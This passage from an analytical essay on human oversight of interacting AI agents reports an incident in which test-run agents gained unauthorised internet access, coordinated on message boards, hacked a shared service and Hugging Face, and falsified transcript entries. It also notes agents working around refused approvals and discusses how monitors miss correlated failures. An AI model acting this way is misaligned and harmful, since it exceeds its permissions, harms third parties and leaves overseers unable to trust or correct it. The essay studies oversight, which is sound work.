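| About 26 May | Agents gained unauthorised internet access | A team at OpenAI observed this and some message-board activity |
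| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the shared service | Staff traced an alert to the run and its message board, but advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use made the service unavailable | Staff found the break-in, replaced the service and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
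| 16–17 July | Message-board activity continued | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert prompted an investigation, and OpenAI found the connection |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had already told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record. OpenAI made the connection almost by accident, when its staff found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack.

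Some OpenAI staff noticed a message board in May and again in June, when they also connected it with the tests. But the company's report says that neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. OpenAI had much of the information it needed to step in before July, but the people with that information and the people who could have acted on it had not put it together.

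OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack either. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but doesn't know which one. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

OpenAI says the safeguards in its AI products, which were missing in this incident, would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. METR didn't test this claim, but it thinks the classifiers, which screen for hacking, would probably have blocked many steps of the attack. That makes a repeat by publicly available agents less likely. However, the lack of hacking safeguards hardly explains why the agents began to communicate, because they had started leaving notes in May, during a training task that needed a file from a protein database.

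Researchers from METR and Redwood spent only six days investigating at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. A commenter on the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, still objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms.

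The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. The researchers couldn't read everything by hand in the time available, so METR gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the agents reading the transcripts had lied, but said it couldn't rule this out.

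## Can a human supervisor keep up with many interacting machines?

METR's researchers couldn't read all their transcripts in time, even though they were studying events that had already finished. A person supervising machines while they work has to notice a problem, understand it and act before it spreads, possibly for several machines at once.

### Supervisory control

The best-known account of this job comes from the American engineer Thomas Sheridan. In supervisory control, a person gives a computer occasional instructions and receives occasional reports, while the computer runs the continuous loop of sensing and acting. The supervisor has five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. For example, a grower with an automatic greenhouse decides what temperature her tomatoes need, programs the controller, checks the readings, takes over when the heating sticks, and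 chooses a better setting next year.

Sheridan and William Verplank also proposed ten levels of automation in 1978. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce them roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the human has fully worked out |
| 2 | Helps to find the options |
| 3 | Suggests one option, which the human need not follow |
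| 4 | Selects an action, which the human may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then tells the human what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the human only if she asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to tell the human |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human |

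From level 7 upwards the human can't prevent the action, and the levels differ mainly in what she hears about it.

The scale became very popular, and the US Army used it, but its standing has declined. Critics complained that nobody had properly tested it and that it leaves out moral responsibility and changes of level while a machine is running. They also doubted that people and machines can substitute for each other as neatly as it implies. Sheridan himself later called it a rudimentary idea, meant to help people think rather than to guide design.

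The scale has a further weakness when machines interact, because it describes one human and one computer. Two trading programs could both be at level 7 on a quiet afternoon and during a crash.

Sheridan's five roles have lasted better, though AI agents have changed them. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents on their own projects. The developers no longer taught the agent separately at the start, because a written plan already served as its instructions. They reviewed finished work as a separate stage, and they spent another stage waiting, which is not on Sheridan's list. One developer said he did other work or just watched YouTube while the agent worked.

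Park and colleagues then looked at what developers wrote on Reddit. In a first sample of 30 discussions, they found 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 73 about monitoring an agent as it ran. Although these counts reflect what developers write about rather than how they spend their time, they suggest that many developers supervise mostly after the agent has stopped. Reviewing afterward is fine for code that nobody has used yet, but much less so for a payment.

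### How many machines can one person manage?

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for this. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use their title's term for the number of robots one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to put it right:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

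If a robot can run for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other four run by themselves, and by the time she has helped each of those four, the first one needs her again.

That leaves her no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four robots would keep this supervisor busy for 60 seconds in every 75, or 80% of the time, so she should probably have three.

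Cummings and Mitchell also point out that robots have to wait for help, because two may need it at the same time or the supervisor may not notice that one is in trouble. They therefore add the waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If the average wait is 15 seconds, the fan-out falls from 5 to 60/30 + 1 = 3. They tested this with a simulation in which one person supervised four unmanned aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Including waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and even the corrected figure is an upper limit.

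All of this assumes the robots are independent. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, say that their predictions for robot teams hold "under certain independence assumptions". These assumptions are reasonable if each robot searches its own field, but they fail if two robots have to push a box together, because the supervisor can't neglect one while she deals with the other.

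An invented illustration shows how much this can matter. Suppose the machines affect one another, so that each intervention causes, on average, half a further intervention somewhere else. Restoring the access of one of Anthropic's feuding agents, for example, might have led another to lock it out again. The further interventions have consequences too, so each original problem leads to

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

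interventions in total. The supervisor's work per problem doubles from 15 seconds to 30, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3, even though each machine is exactly as good as before.

If each intervention causes *b* others on average, each problem takes 1/(1 − *b*) interventions in total. When *b* is 0.8, that is five interventions, or 75 seconds, and the supervisor can't manage even two machines. When *b* reaches 1, she never finishes. *b* is the loop gain of her workload, and she can't measure it by testing machines one at a time. Interaction can also reduce her work, since correcting an instruction that ten agents share may save nine other corrections. She would need to know whether interaction adds to her work or reduces it before deciding how many machines to take on.

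Better tools can let a supervisor handle more machines without giving the supervisor more control over them. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface for people who run several coding agents at once. In a controlled study, the 16 participants completed more tasks, ran more agents at a time and spent less effort keeping track of them. But they did not gain control over the agents. They knew when an agent needed them but not always how to steer it, and some felt less familiar with the code because the interface did the tracking for them.

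### The ironies of automation

That last result fits the main irony Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it: the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their grasp of what is going on. They are then least prepared when they are most needed, because the machine does the routine work that would have kept them in practice and leaves them only the rare emergencies.

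Tsamados and colleagues give the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of an Air France flight from Rio to Paris as examples. They say the operators in both cases could not work out what had failed or how to fix it. They add that organisations often conclude from such failures that the human couldn't cope and so automate more, which gives the next operator even less practice.

Operators also lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and being able to tell what will probably happen next. Too much work can destroy it, but so can too little, because bored people stop paying attention. In the simulation with four aircraft, failing to notice that an aircraft needed help caused more delay than anything else. Cummings and Mitchell also examined a highly automated version, in which the operator mostly handled exceptions. The automation should have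 removed most of the queues, but lost situation awareness alone still cut the predicted capacity by 36%.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are more prone to it when they see the suggestion before forming their own view. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to guard against this bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it.

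People and machines do not reliably correct each other's mistakes. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. They did worse than that benchmark when making decisions, but better when creating things. Where the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI by itself.

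This last finding is often a reason to suspect automation bias, but it is at least as much a reason to suspect that people overrule correct suggestions. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100. A person who accepts everything it suggests will also be right in 90. If she instead corrects five of its ten errors but wrongly overrules nine of its correct answers, she will be right in 86. She has lowered the average accuracy, but she may still be useful if the five errors she corrected included the catastrophic ones.

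### Approving without looking

An AI agent that asks permission for everything soon tires its user, who may then stop paying attention to what she approves. This is called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners who became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust.

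Some people turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on a mode that lets the agent do anything without asking, because the alternative could be hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Since the reports cover only mishaps, they don't show how often automatic approval ends well.

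An experiment from August 2026 suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions an AI model referred to them. A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

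| Group | Average prompts per person | Share of overreach prompts approved | Share of overreach actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Saw what a model referred to them | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who received the most prompts blocked the most overreach. Those who set their own rules blocked the least, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when the assistant asked. The people who set their own rules felt no less in control than the others.

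Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, since the whole session took about 11 minutes. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they had already protected themselves. The comparison is also imperfect, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts and Yan recruited some of the third group separately. The difference in blocking between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. An approval isn't always a mistake, either. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. But 12 of the 34 people in the first group let it read their private messages, which is harder to explain away.

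Requiring approval also gives less protection than it seems to if the agent tries to get around a refusal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to proceed after the user denies a request. They can also do more than the user asked while staying within their permissions. A supervisor who refuses one action may have to keep refusing variations of it, which adds to her workload.

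### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent does the task herself less often, so she gradually loses the skill she needs to judge the agent's work. A beginner may never acquire that skill.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If a tired supervisor approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can reward plans with those qualities. Such plans make the next supervisor less careful, so her approvals become even less informative. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as approval counts as success.

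The first part of the argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were using AI to do their own work, whereas an overseer is supposed to check someone else's. She might keep her skills longer because she is looking for mistakes, or lose them faster because she no longer writes anything. Finding out would require a study that follows overseers for months. The feedback loop is worrying, but it is also a hypothesis.

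One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search results give people something to evaluate, whereas they are asked to authorise an agent's actions partway through a plan. That seems right for agents that work quickly, but someone who gets a finished report from an agent once a week is much more like a person reading search results.

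They propose many remedies, and the cheaper ones look worth trying whether or not the whole argument is correct. A supervisor can write down her own decision before she sees the agent's. An organisation can limit the length of shifts, and have people do the task without AI from time to time. It can also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. (Measuring supervisors in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.)

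Practising without AI helps less when problems come from how agents interact. A developer can maintain her programming skills by writing programs herself, but she can't practise a manual version of predicting how thirty agents will affect one another, because nobody did that job before the agents existed. The closest substitute would be a simulator in which she can watch groups of agents go wrong and try to stop them.

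### From supervisor to teammate

Tsamados and colleagues think that supervision is the wrong model for AI systems built on foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. These systems work too fast for people to check, often can't detect when a task is beyond their abilities, and behave unpredictably, so a supervisor doesn't know what abnormal behaviour would look like. They also need more human input than older automation, because people have to keep prompting them and verifying their output. Tsamados and colleagues use the term "negative control" for supervision in which a person steps in only when something goes wrong. The alternative is "positive control", in which people help shape the system's behaviour throughout.

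They hope to achieve this with human–machine teaming, in which people and machines work together and shift tasks between them as circumstances change. A team of this kind has four requirements:

- a shared picture of the task, of each member's role, and of what each can and can't do;
- communication in both directions, including warnings about malfunctions;
- commitment, so that members stick to an announced action and any departure from it stands out;
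- conventions, which members build up by working together and which make their behaviour more predictable.

The article describes several obstacles. Few tests have been done outside the laboratory. A review of 76 studies found mostly simulations and computer games, and teams in such studies typically work together only briefly. Realistic tests are expensive, partly because foundation models need so much computing power. Researchers also lack clear measures of whether a team behaves legally and ethically, as opposed to efficiently. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge whether a team keeps it under control. The shared picture may be the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody can fully interpret what a foundation model represents.

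Even if people overcame all this, the proposal would cover only part of the problem. Tsamados and colleagues discuss control between humans and machines, but not between machines. But *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article on Australian Army plans for teams of soldiers and robots, warns that the dependencies among members become harder to manage as a team grows, and that one error can snowball. A person working with four agents is in four of the team's ten pairs of members. With 19 agents, she is in only 19 of 190 pairs, so most of the teamwork takes place between agents.

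The agents that attacked Hugging Face pose a problem for this approach. They shared what they knew, warned newcomers, announced plans, waited briefly for vetoes and developed conventions. They were in many ways an excellent team, but the team included no humans. Good teamwork gives people control only if they are members of the team and the others have reason to listen to them.

Teaming still seems better than supervision when one person works closely with one or two agents, as when a doctor discusses a diagnosis with a program. The article acknowledges that supervision may become the main approach again if AI systems become more predictable.

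### Machines that watch machines

If people are too slow to supervise interacting machines, other machines may be able to do it. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) gives two examples. In one proposed traffic system, a program at the junction grants or refuses each driverless car's request to cross. In finance, regulators increasingly use AI to look for signs of market abuse in automated trading. Developers similarly have one company's model criticise a plan by another company's model until the two models agree.

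A machine supervisor doesn't get bored, and it can read everything. Its job may also be much easier than those of the machines it watches. For example, a program that coordinates cars at a junction only has to make sure that no two cars occupy the same space at the same time, and an engineer can test whether it does. The program doesn't need to be able to drive. Judging whether an AI agent's plan is a sensible way to carry out somebody's wishes is much harder, and may require a monitor about as complicated as the agent.

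Complicated monitors make mistakes. Yan also built a gatekeeper that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by what they can do, so that a user can forbid a whole category. The gatekeeper failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools outside it. Referring doubtful cases to the user cut the share of forbidden tools it missed to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. These were ordinary tools with honest descriptions, and the gatekeeper might miss more if someone tried to deceive it.

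One could add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. Suppose the first misses 10 harmful actions out of 100. If the second also misses one in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, only one action gets through on average. But suppose five of the ten are of a kind that both monitors always miss, perhaps because both run on the same model. The second monitor then catches nine-tenths of the other five, so 5.5 get through on average. A third similar monitor would reduce this to 5.05, and adding more would never bring it below five.

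Each monitor also needs to be checked. If another machine always does the checking, the series never ends, and Dodig-Crnkovic notes that every added layer makes it harder to reconstruct what caused an outcome. In practice, people check the last monitor themselves. They decide what it should look for, test it with planted cases and read a sample of what it let through. They can do this at human speed, which is an advantage, but they are now supervising a monitor instead of the machines it watches, so they depend on having told it to look for the right things. For example, a monitor that inspects each agent separately could miss harm caused by a combination of individually harmless actions.

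People also have to deal with the alerts. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches nine of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions will produce about 109 alerts, of which only one in 12 will be genuine. The person who reads them has far less to do than before, but like other users, she ends up clicking through prompts that are nearly always harmless.

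Even a perfect monitor can't help if people ignore what it finds. In Yan's second group, the screening model referred all seven overreaching actions to the human supervisors, who approved 142 of the 308 requests. At OpenAI, an alert led staff to the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they advised that the run did not need to stop.

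## When is human control over interacting systems meaningful?

The OpenAI staff who looked into that alert had some oversight of the agents, because they could have pressed for the run to stop, but few people would say that the staff controlled them. They lacked what campaigners against autonomous weapons call "meaningful human control", which is control that people have in practice and not only formally.

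According to Wood (2026), Richard Moyes coined the phrase when his campaign group, Article 36, called on the British government to regulate weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The group wanted humans to have meaningful control over each individual attack. The adjective mattered because a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but contributes very little. Article 36 said little about what would make control meaningful, though, and the phrase later spread to medicine and driverless cars. (Diplomats in the UN talks on such weapons now speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead.)

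### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential definition. It draws on the philosophy of free will, in which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that for people to control their actions, the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps her from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first condition, because she sees the reason to go but can't act on it. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result, because she chose to rely on it.

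Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act. They propose two conditions, both of which are necessary for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate the humans from the effects.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

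The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the match at Wimbledon, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's final too. The fan's belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he has won, because she would believe it even if he had lost.

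Machines can also be right by luck. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs very accurately, but it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore not enough to show tracking, which depends on what the system would do if the relevant facts or reasons were different. A weapon, for example, would have to detect children at the target and hold its fire if its commander would regard their presence as a reason not to attack.

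Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. A lift door that reopens when it touches someone responds to the reason not to crush people, even though nobody decides to reopen it. Tracing allows the responsible person to have acted much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink, knowing that she would drive.

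Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the conditions to judge a dispute about weapons. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow procedures such as NATO's when they plan an attack and choose the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller need not be close to the action in space or time. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, because a general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law where it will be used and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. She may be unable to make these judgements even if a procedure requires them.

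They also describe a case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The programmers meet one half of the tracing condition and the commanders meet the other, but no single person meets both, so there is a responsibility gap. The same gap can easily arise when machines interact, since each machine has its own designers and operators.

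Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is partly why she is to blame.

### Instructions for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can aim for:

- The system has an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations in which it should operate.
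- The humans and the machines have appropriate and compatible pictures of the situation and of one another.
- Each human's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the machines' actions to the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers nine principles, drawn from work on weapons, driverless cars and healthcare. Two of them are tracking and tracing. The other seven ask people to:

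- distinguish those close to the operation, such as a driver, from distant ones, such as regulators, since both can exercise control;
- consider the whole system and how its parts interact;
- apply the idea to systems already in use as well as to new designs;
- provide for improvement, through deliberate changes such as software updates or through what users and machines learn from experience;
- involve a broad range of affected people in design and evaluation;
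- make clear who does what when a human and a machine share control;
- build in redundancy, so that a single failure doesn't lead to catastrophe.

This advice is sensible, but Calvert's framework centres on one autonomous technology and its user. It treats other machines as part of the operating environment, along with bystanders and the physical surroundings. As with Robbins's list for envelopes, two designers could therefore each follow the framework carefully without anyone examining their machines together. The principle of considering the whole system would help only if someone defined the system to include both machines.

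### Two aircraft near Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. Each had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so that they don't send both the same way.

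BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both systems warn their crews of traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's crew begins to descend |
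| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tells the controller that it is making a TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction.

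The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. TCAS equipment could send its instructions to controllers automatically, but this function was not yet in use. The controller therefore could not have heard of the Boeing's descent until its crew reported it, 13 seconds before the collision. He was also wrong about the Boeing's position, telling the Tupolev's crew to expect it on their right when it was on their left.

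### Whose reasons did the aircraft track?

Everyone involved wanted to avoid a collision, and both the controller's instruction and the TCAS instructions served that purpose. A rough calculation shows what went wrong. Each aircraft actually descended by about 1,100 feet. If the Tupolev had instead climbed at the standard 1,500 feet per minute for the last 30 seconds, it would have risen by about 750 feet. The vertical distance between the aircraft would then have depended on what both crews did:

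| | Boeing descends, as TCAS advised | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS advised** | 1,850 feet | 750 feet |
| **Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed** | 0 feet | 1,100 feet |

Three of the four combinations of the two crews' actions would have kept the aircraft apart. The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed at its altitude, and the TCAS plan would have left more distance between the aircraft. They collided because one crew followed the controller's plan while the other followed TCAS.

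The two machines, the two crews and the controller together did not track the reason they all shared. Which way the Tupolev went probably depended a good deal on the controller having spoken seven seconds before TCAS issued its instruction, and that timing was as irrelevant to what mattered as the snow in the wolf pictures. If he had spoken ten seconds later, the crew might already have been climbing.

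The machines' instructions were compatible, but the machines did not adapt when one crew disregarded its instruction. This version of TCAS could reverse an instruction if conditions changed, but the recorded data show no reversal, and the machines only instructed both crews to do more of the same. The machines therefore tracked the pilots' reasons imperfectly, and the humans were not solely responsible for the failure.

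Although the Tupolev's crew gave the human controller the last word, he had very little control over the outcome. He could choose which way the Tupolev went, but the result of that choice depended on what the Boeing did, and he didn't know what TCAS had told the Boeing's crew.

The controller's instruction might have worked if pilots had been required to ignore TCAS whenever a controller was handling their flight. But TCAS was a backup for controllers' mistakes, and such a rule would have removed that backup in a case where the controller had noticed the danger late. For interacting systems, Calvert's redundancy principle should therefore also require that everyone know which safeguard to follow when two disagree, because otherwise two safeguards can be worse than one.

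### Which instruction comes first?

Before the accident, pilots could find several answers to that question. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, said pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. Another ICAO document described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their best judgement. A leaflet from the European aviation authorities was clearer and told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but said pilots must follow it when the two disagreed, except under their emergency authority. The Tupolev's own flight manual said the most important ways to avoid a collision were to look out of the window and carry out controllers' instructions correctly, and described TCAS as an additional instrument.

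An ICAO rule barred controllers from interfering with an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The rule did not apply to the Tupolev because its crew had no TCAS manoeuvre to report.

The investigators listed these incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes of the accident. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* explains that ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the procedures differently. ICAO has since clarified that pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and that they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. American pilots were already doing this, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots.

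Humans remain in control under the new rule, even though it puts a machine's instruction above a human's. People wrote the rule, and pilots still fly the aircraft and may refuse an instruction that would endanger it. The controller has lost a power that he could not use well in the last half-minute. Each crew can now expect the other to do its part of the same plan, which is necessary for their shared purpose to determine the outcome.

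### Control exercised beforehand

Wood argues in *Ethics and Information Technology* that rules people set in advance can provide meaningful control even over weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its user can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when tanks may be out but farmers probably aren't. She can also limit its range, make it switch itself off after an hour, require matching readings from several sensors, and program it not to attack anything bearing certain markings. Each limit rules out some of the weapon's possible actions, which brings its behaviour closer to what she intends.

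Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be only in the policy loop, and he calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending". A program that recommends targets can instead be "will-offloading" if officers defer to it, even though a human makes every decision to fire. On this view, someone may have more control over a weapon that nobody supervises than over one whose every shot she approves. Wood adds that requiring direct control over each attack, which he calls a ban in disguise, would rule out existing missile defences, many of which work without human approval or supervision.

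Wood's argument depends on the assumptions that users act in good faith and understand the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and that the weapon does not learn in the field. He also separates control over a weapon from control over outcomes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing controls the grenade, although he can't be certain that no civilians are inside.

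Unlike bulldozers, another army's machines might change their behaviour in response to the weapon. Suppose two countries guard a border with drones. The first country's system launches *a* drones for each new one it detects on the other side, and the second country's system launches *b*. The loop gain is *a* × *b*. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 1, the gain is 0.8 and a chance encounter dies down. If *b* is 1.5 instead, the gain is 1.2 and the encounter grows.

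The first country's commander can choose *a*, but she can't tell whether 0.8 is safe unless she knows something about *b*. If she is sure that *b* is at most 2, any value of *a* below 0.5 is safe. If *b* could be anything, no value of *a* above zero is certain to be safe.

She would do better to cap the number of drones her side can launch at, say, ten. That limit holds whatever the other machines do. But it does not limit what the other side sends in reply, or what its generals conclude when they see ten armed drones at the border.

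So Wood's argument seems strong for control over the weapon but weaker for control over the encounter. By his own standard, the user must be able to reasonably foresee what her weapon will bring about, and she can't do this if the result depends on rules she has never seen. Excluding weapons that learn in the field doesn't fully solve this problem, since the other side's weapons may be learning even if hers are not. She can still rely on limits that hold however the other machines behave. A price limit on the mutual fund's selling program in the Flash Crash would have been such a limit.

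Unknown machines are less of a problem if they follow a known standard. The TCAS units on the two aircraft near Überlingen could coordinate because both used the same rules, even though the crews were strangers. Once crews also have to obey TCAS, a pilot can expect the other aircraft to go the opposite way without knowing anything about its airline. Enemies have much less reason to tell each other how their machines will respond.

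### Is the idea too vague?

A common objection to "meaningful human control" is that the concept is too abstract to guide people who build or inspect machines. Philosophers who work with the concept also see room for improvement. For instance, in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in it before helping designers apply it.

Calvert replies that the breadth of the idea is a strength, because it covers everyone from a machine's user to the regulator, and that his principles provide the practical steps. But he acknowledges that tracking is hard to capture in his framework and that the details of shared control depend on the application.

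Much of the vagueness lies in which reasons count as "relevant", and whether Wood really disagrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven depends on the answer. Wood objects to their tracking condition on the grounds that he controls his office thermostat even though it can't respond to moral reasons. For example, it wouldn't raise the temperature if a visiting colleague had a medical condition that made the cold dangerous. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon that can't respect the laws of war may still satisfy the condition if it responds to the reasons of the commander who deliberately uses it unlawfully. By that standard, the thermostat probably satisfies it too, because it responds to Wood's reasons for wanting a certain temperature.

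A vague standard can still settle clear cases. The soldier who presses a button by reflex fails it however it is interpreted, and so does the program that looks for snow. Settling clear cases may be enough for a designer looking for weaknesses, but an inspector who has to pass or fail a system needs a more definite standard.

### When the owners disagree

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track human reasons, but they don't specify whose. For a single machine, there is often a sensible answer. They suggest, for example, that a driverless car should follow traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

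It is harder to judge whether human control is meaningful when the machines have different owners. For example, whether the colluding programs in Calvano's simulation would satisfy the tracking condition depends on whether customers' reasons count as well as the firms'.

One reply is that this is a moral disagreement about whose interests count, and that the definition is right to expose it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whether a system satisfies the tracking condition because they disagree about which norms it should follow. That seems fair, but someone still has to settle the disagreement. A competition authority can do so for two shops in the same country, while two countries with border drones may have no authority that both would obey.

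Sometimes no outcome can satisfy everyone, as when Anthropic gave its three agents conflicting instructions. A person who gives all the instructions can say which matters most. But when the instructions come from several people, the agents can at most track a procedure that all those people would accept for settling the conflict.

### An overseer in name only

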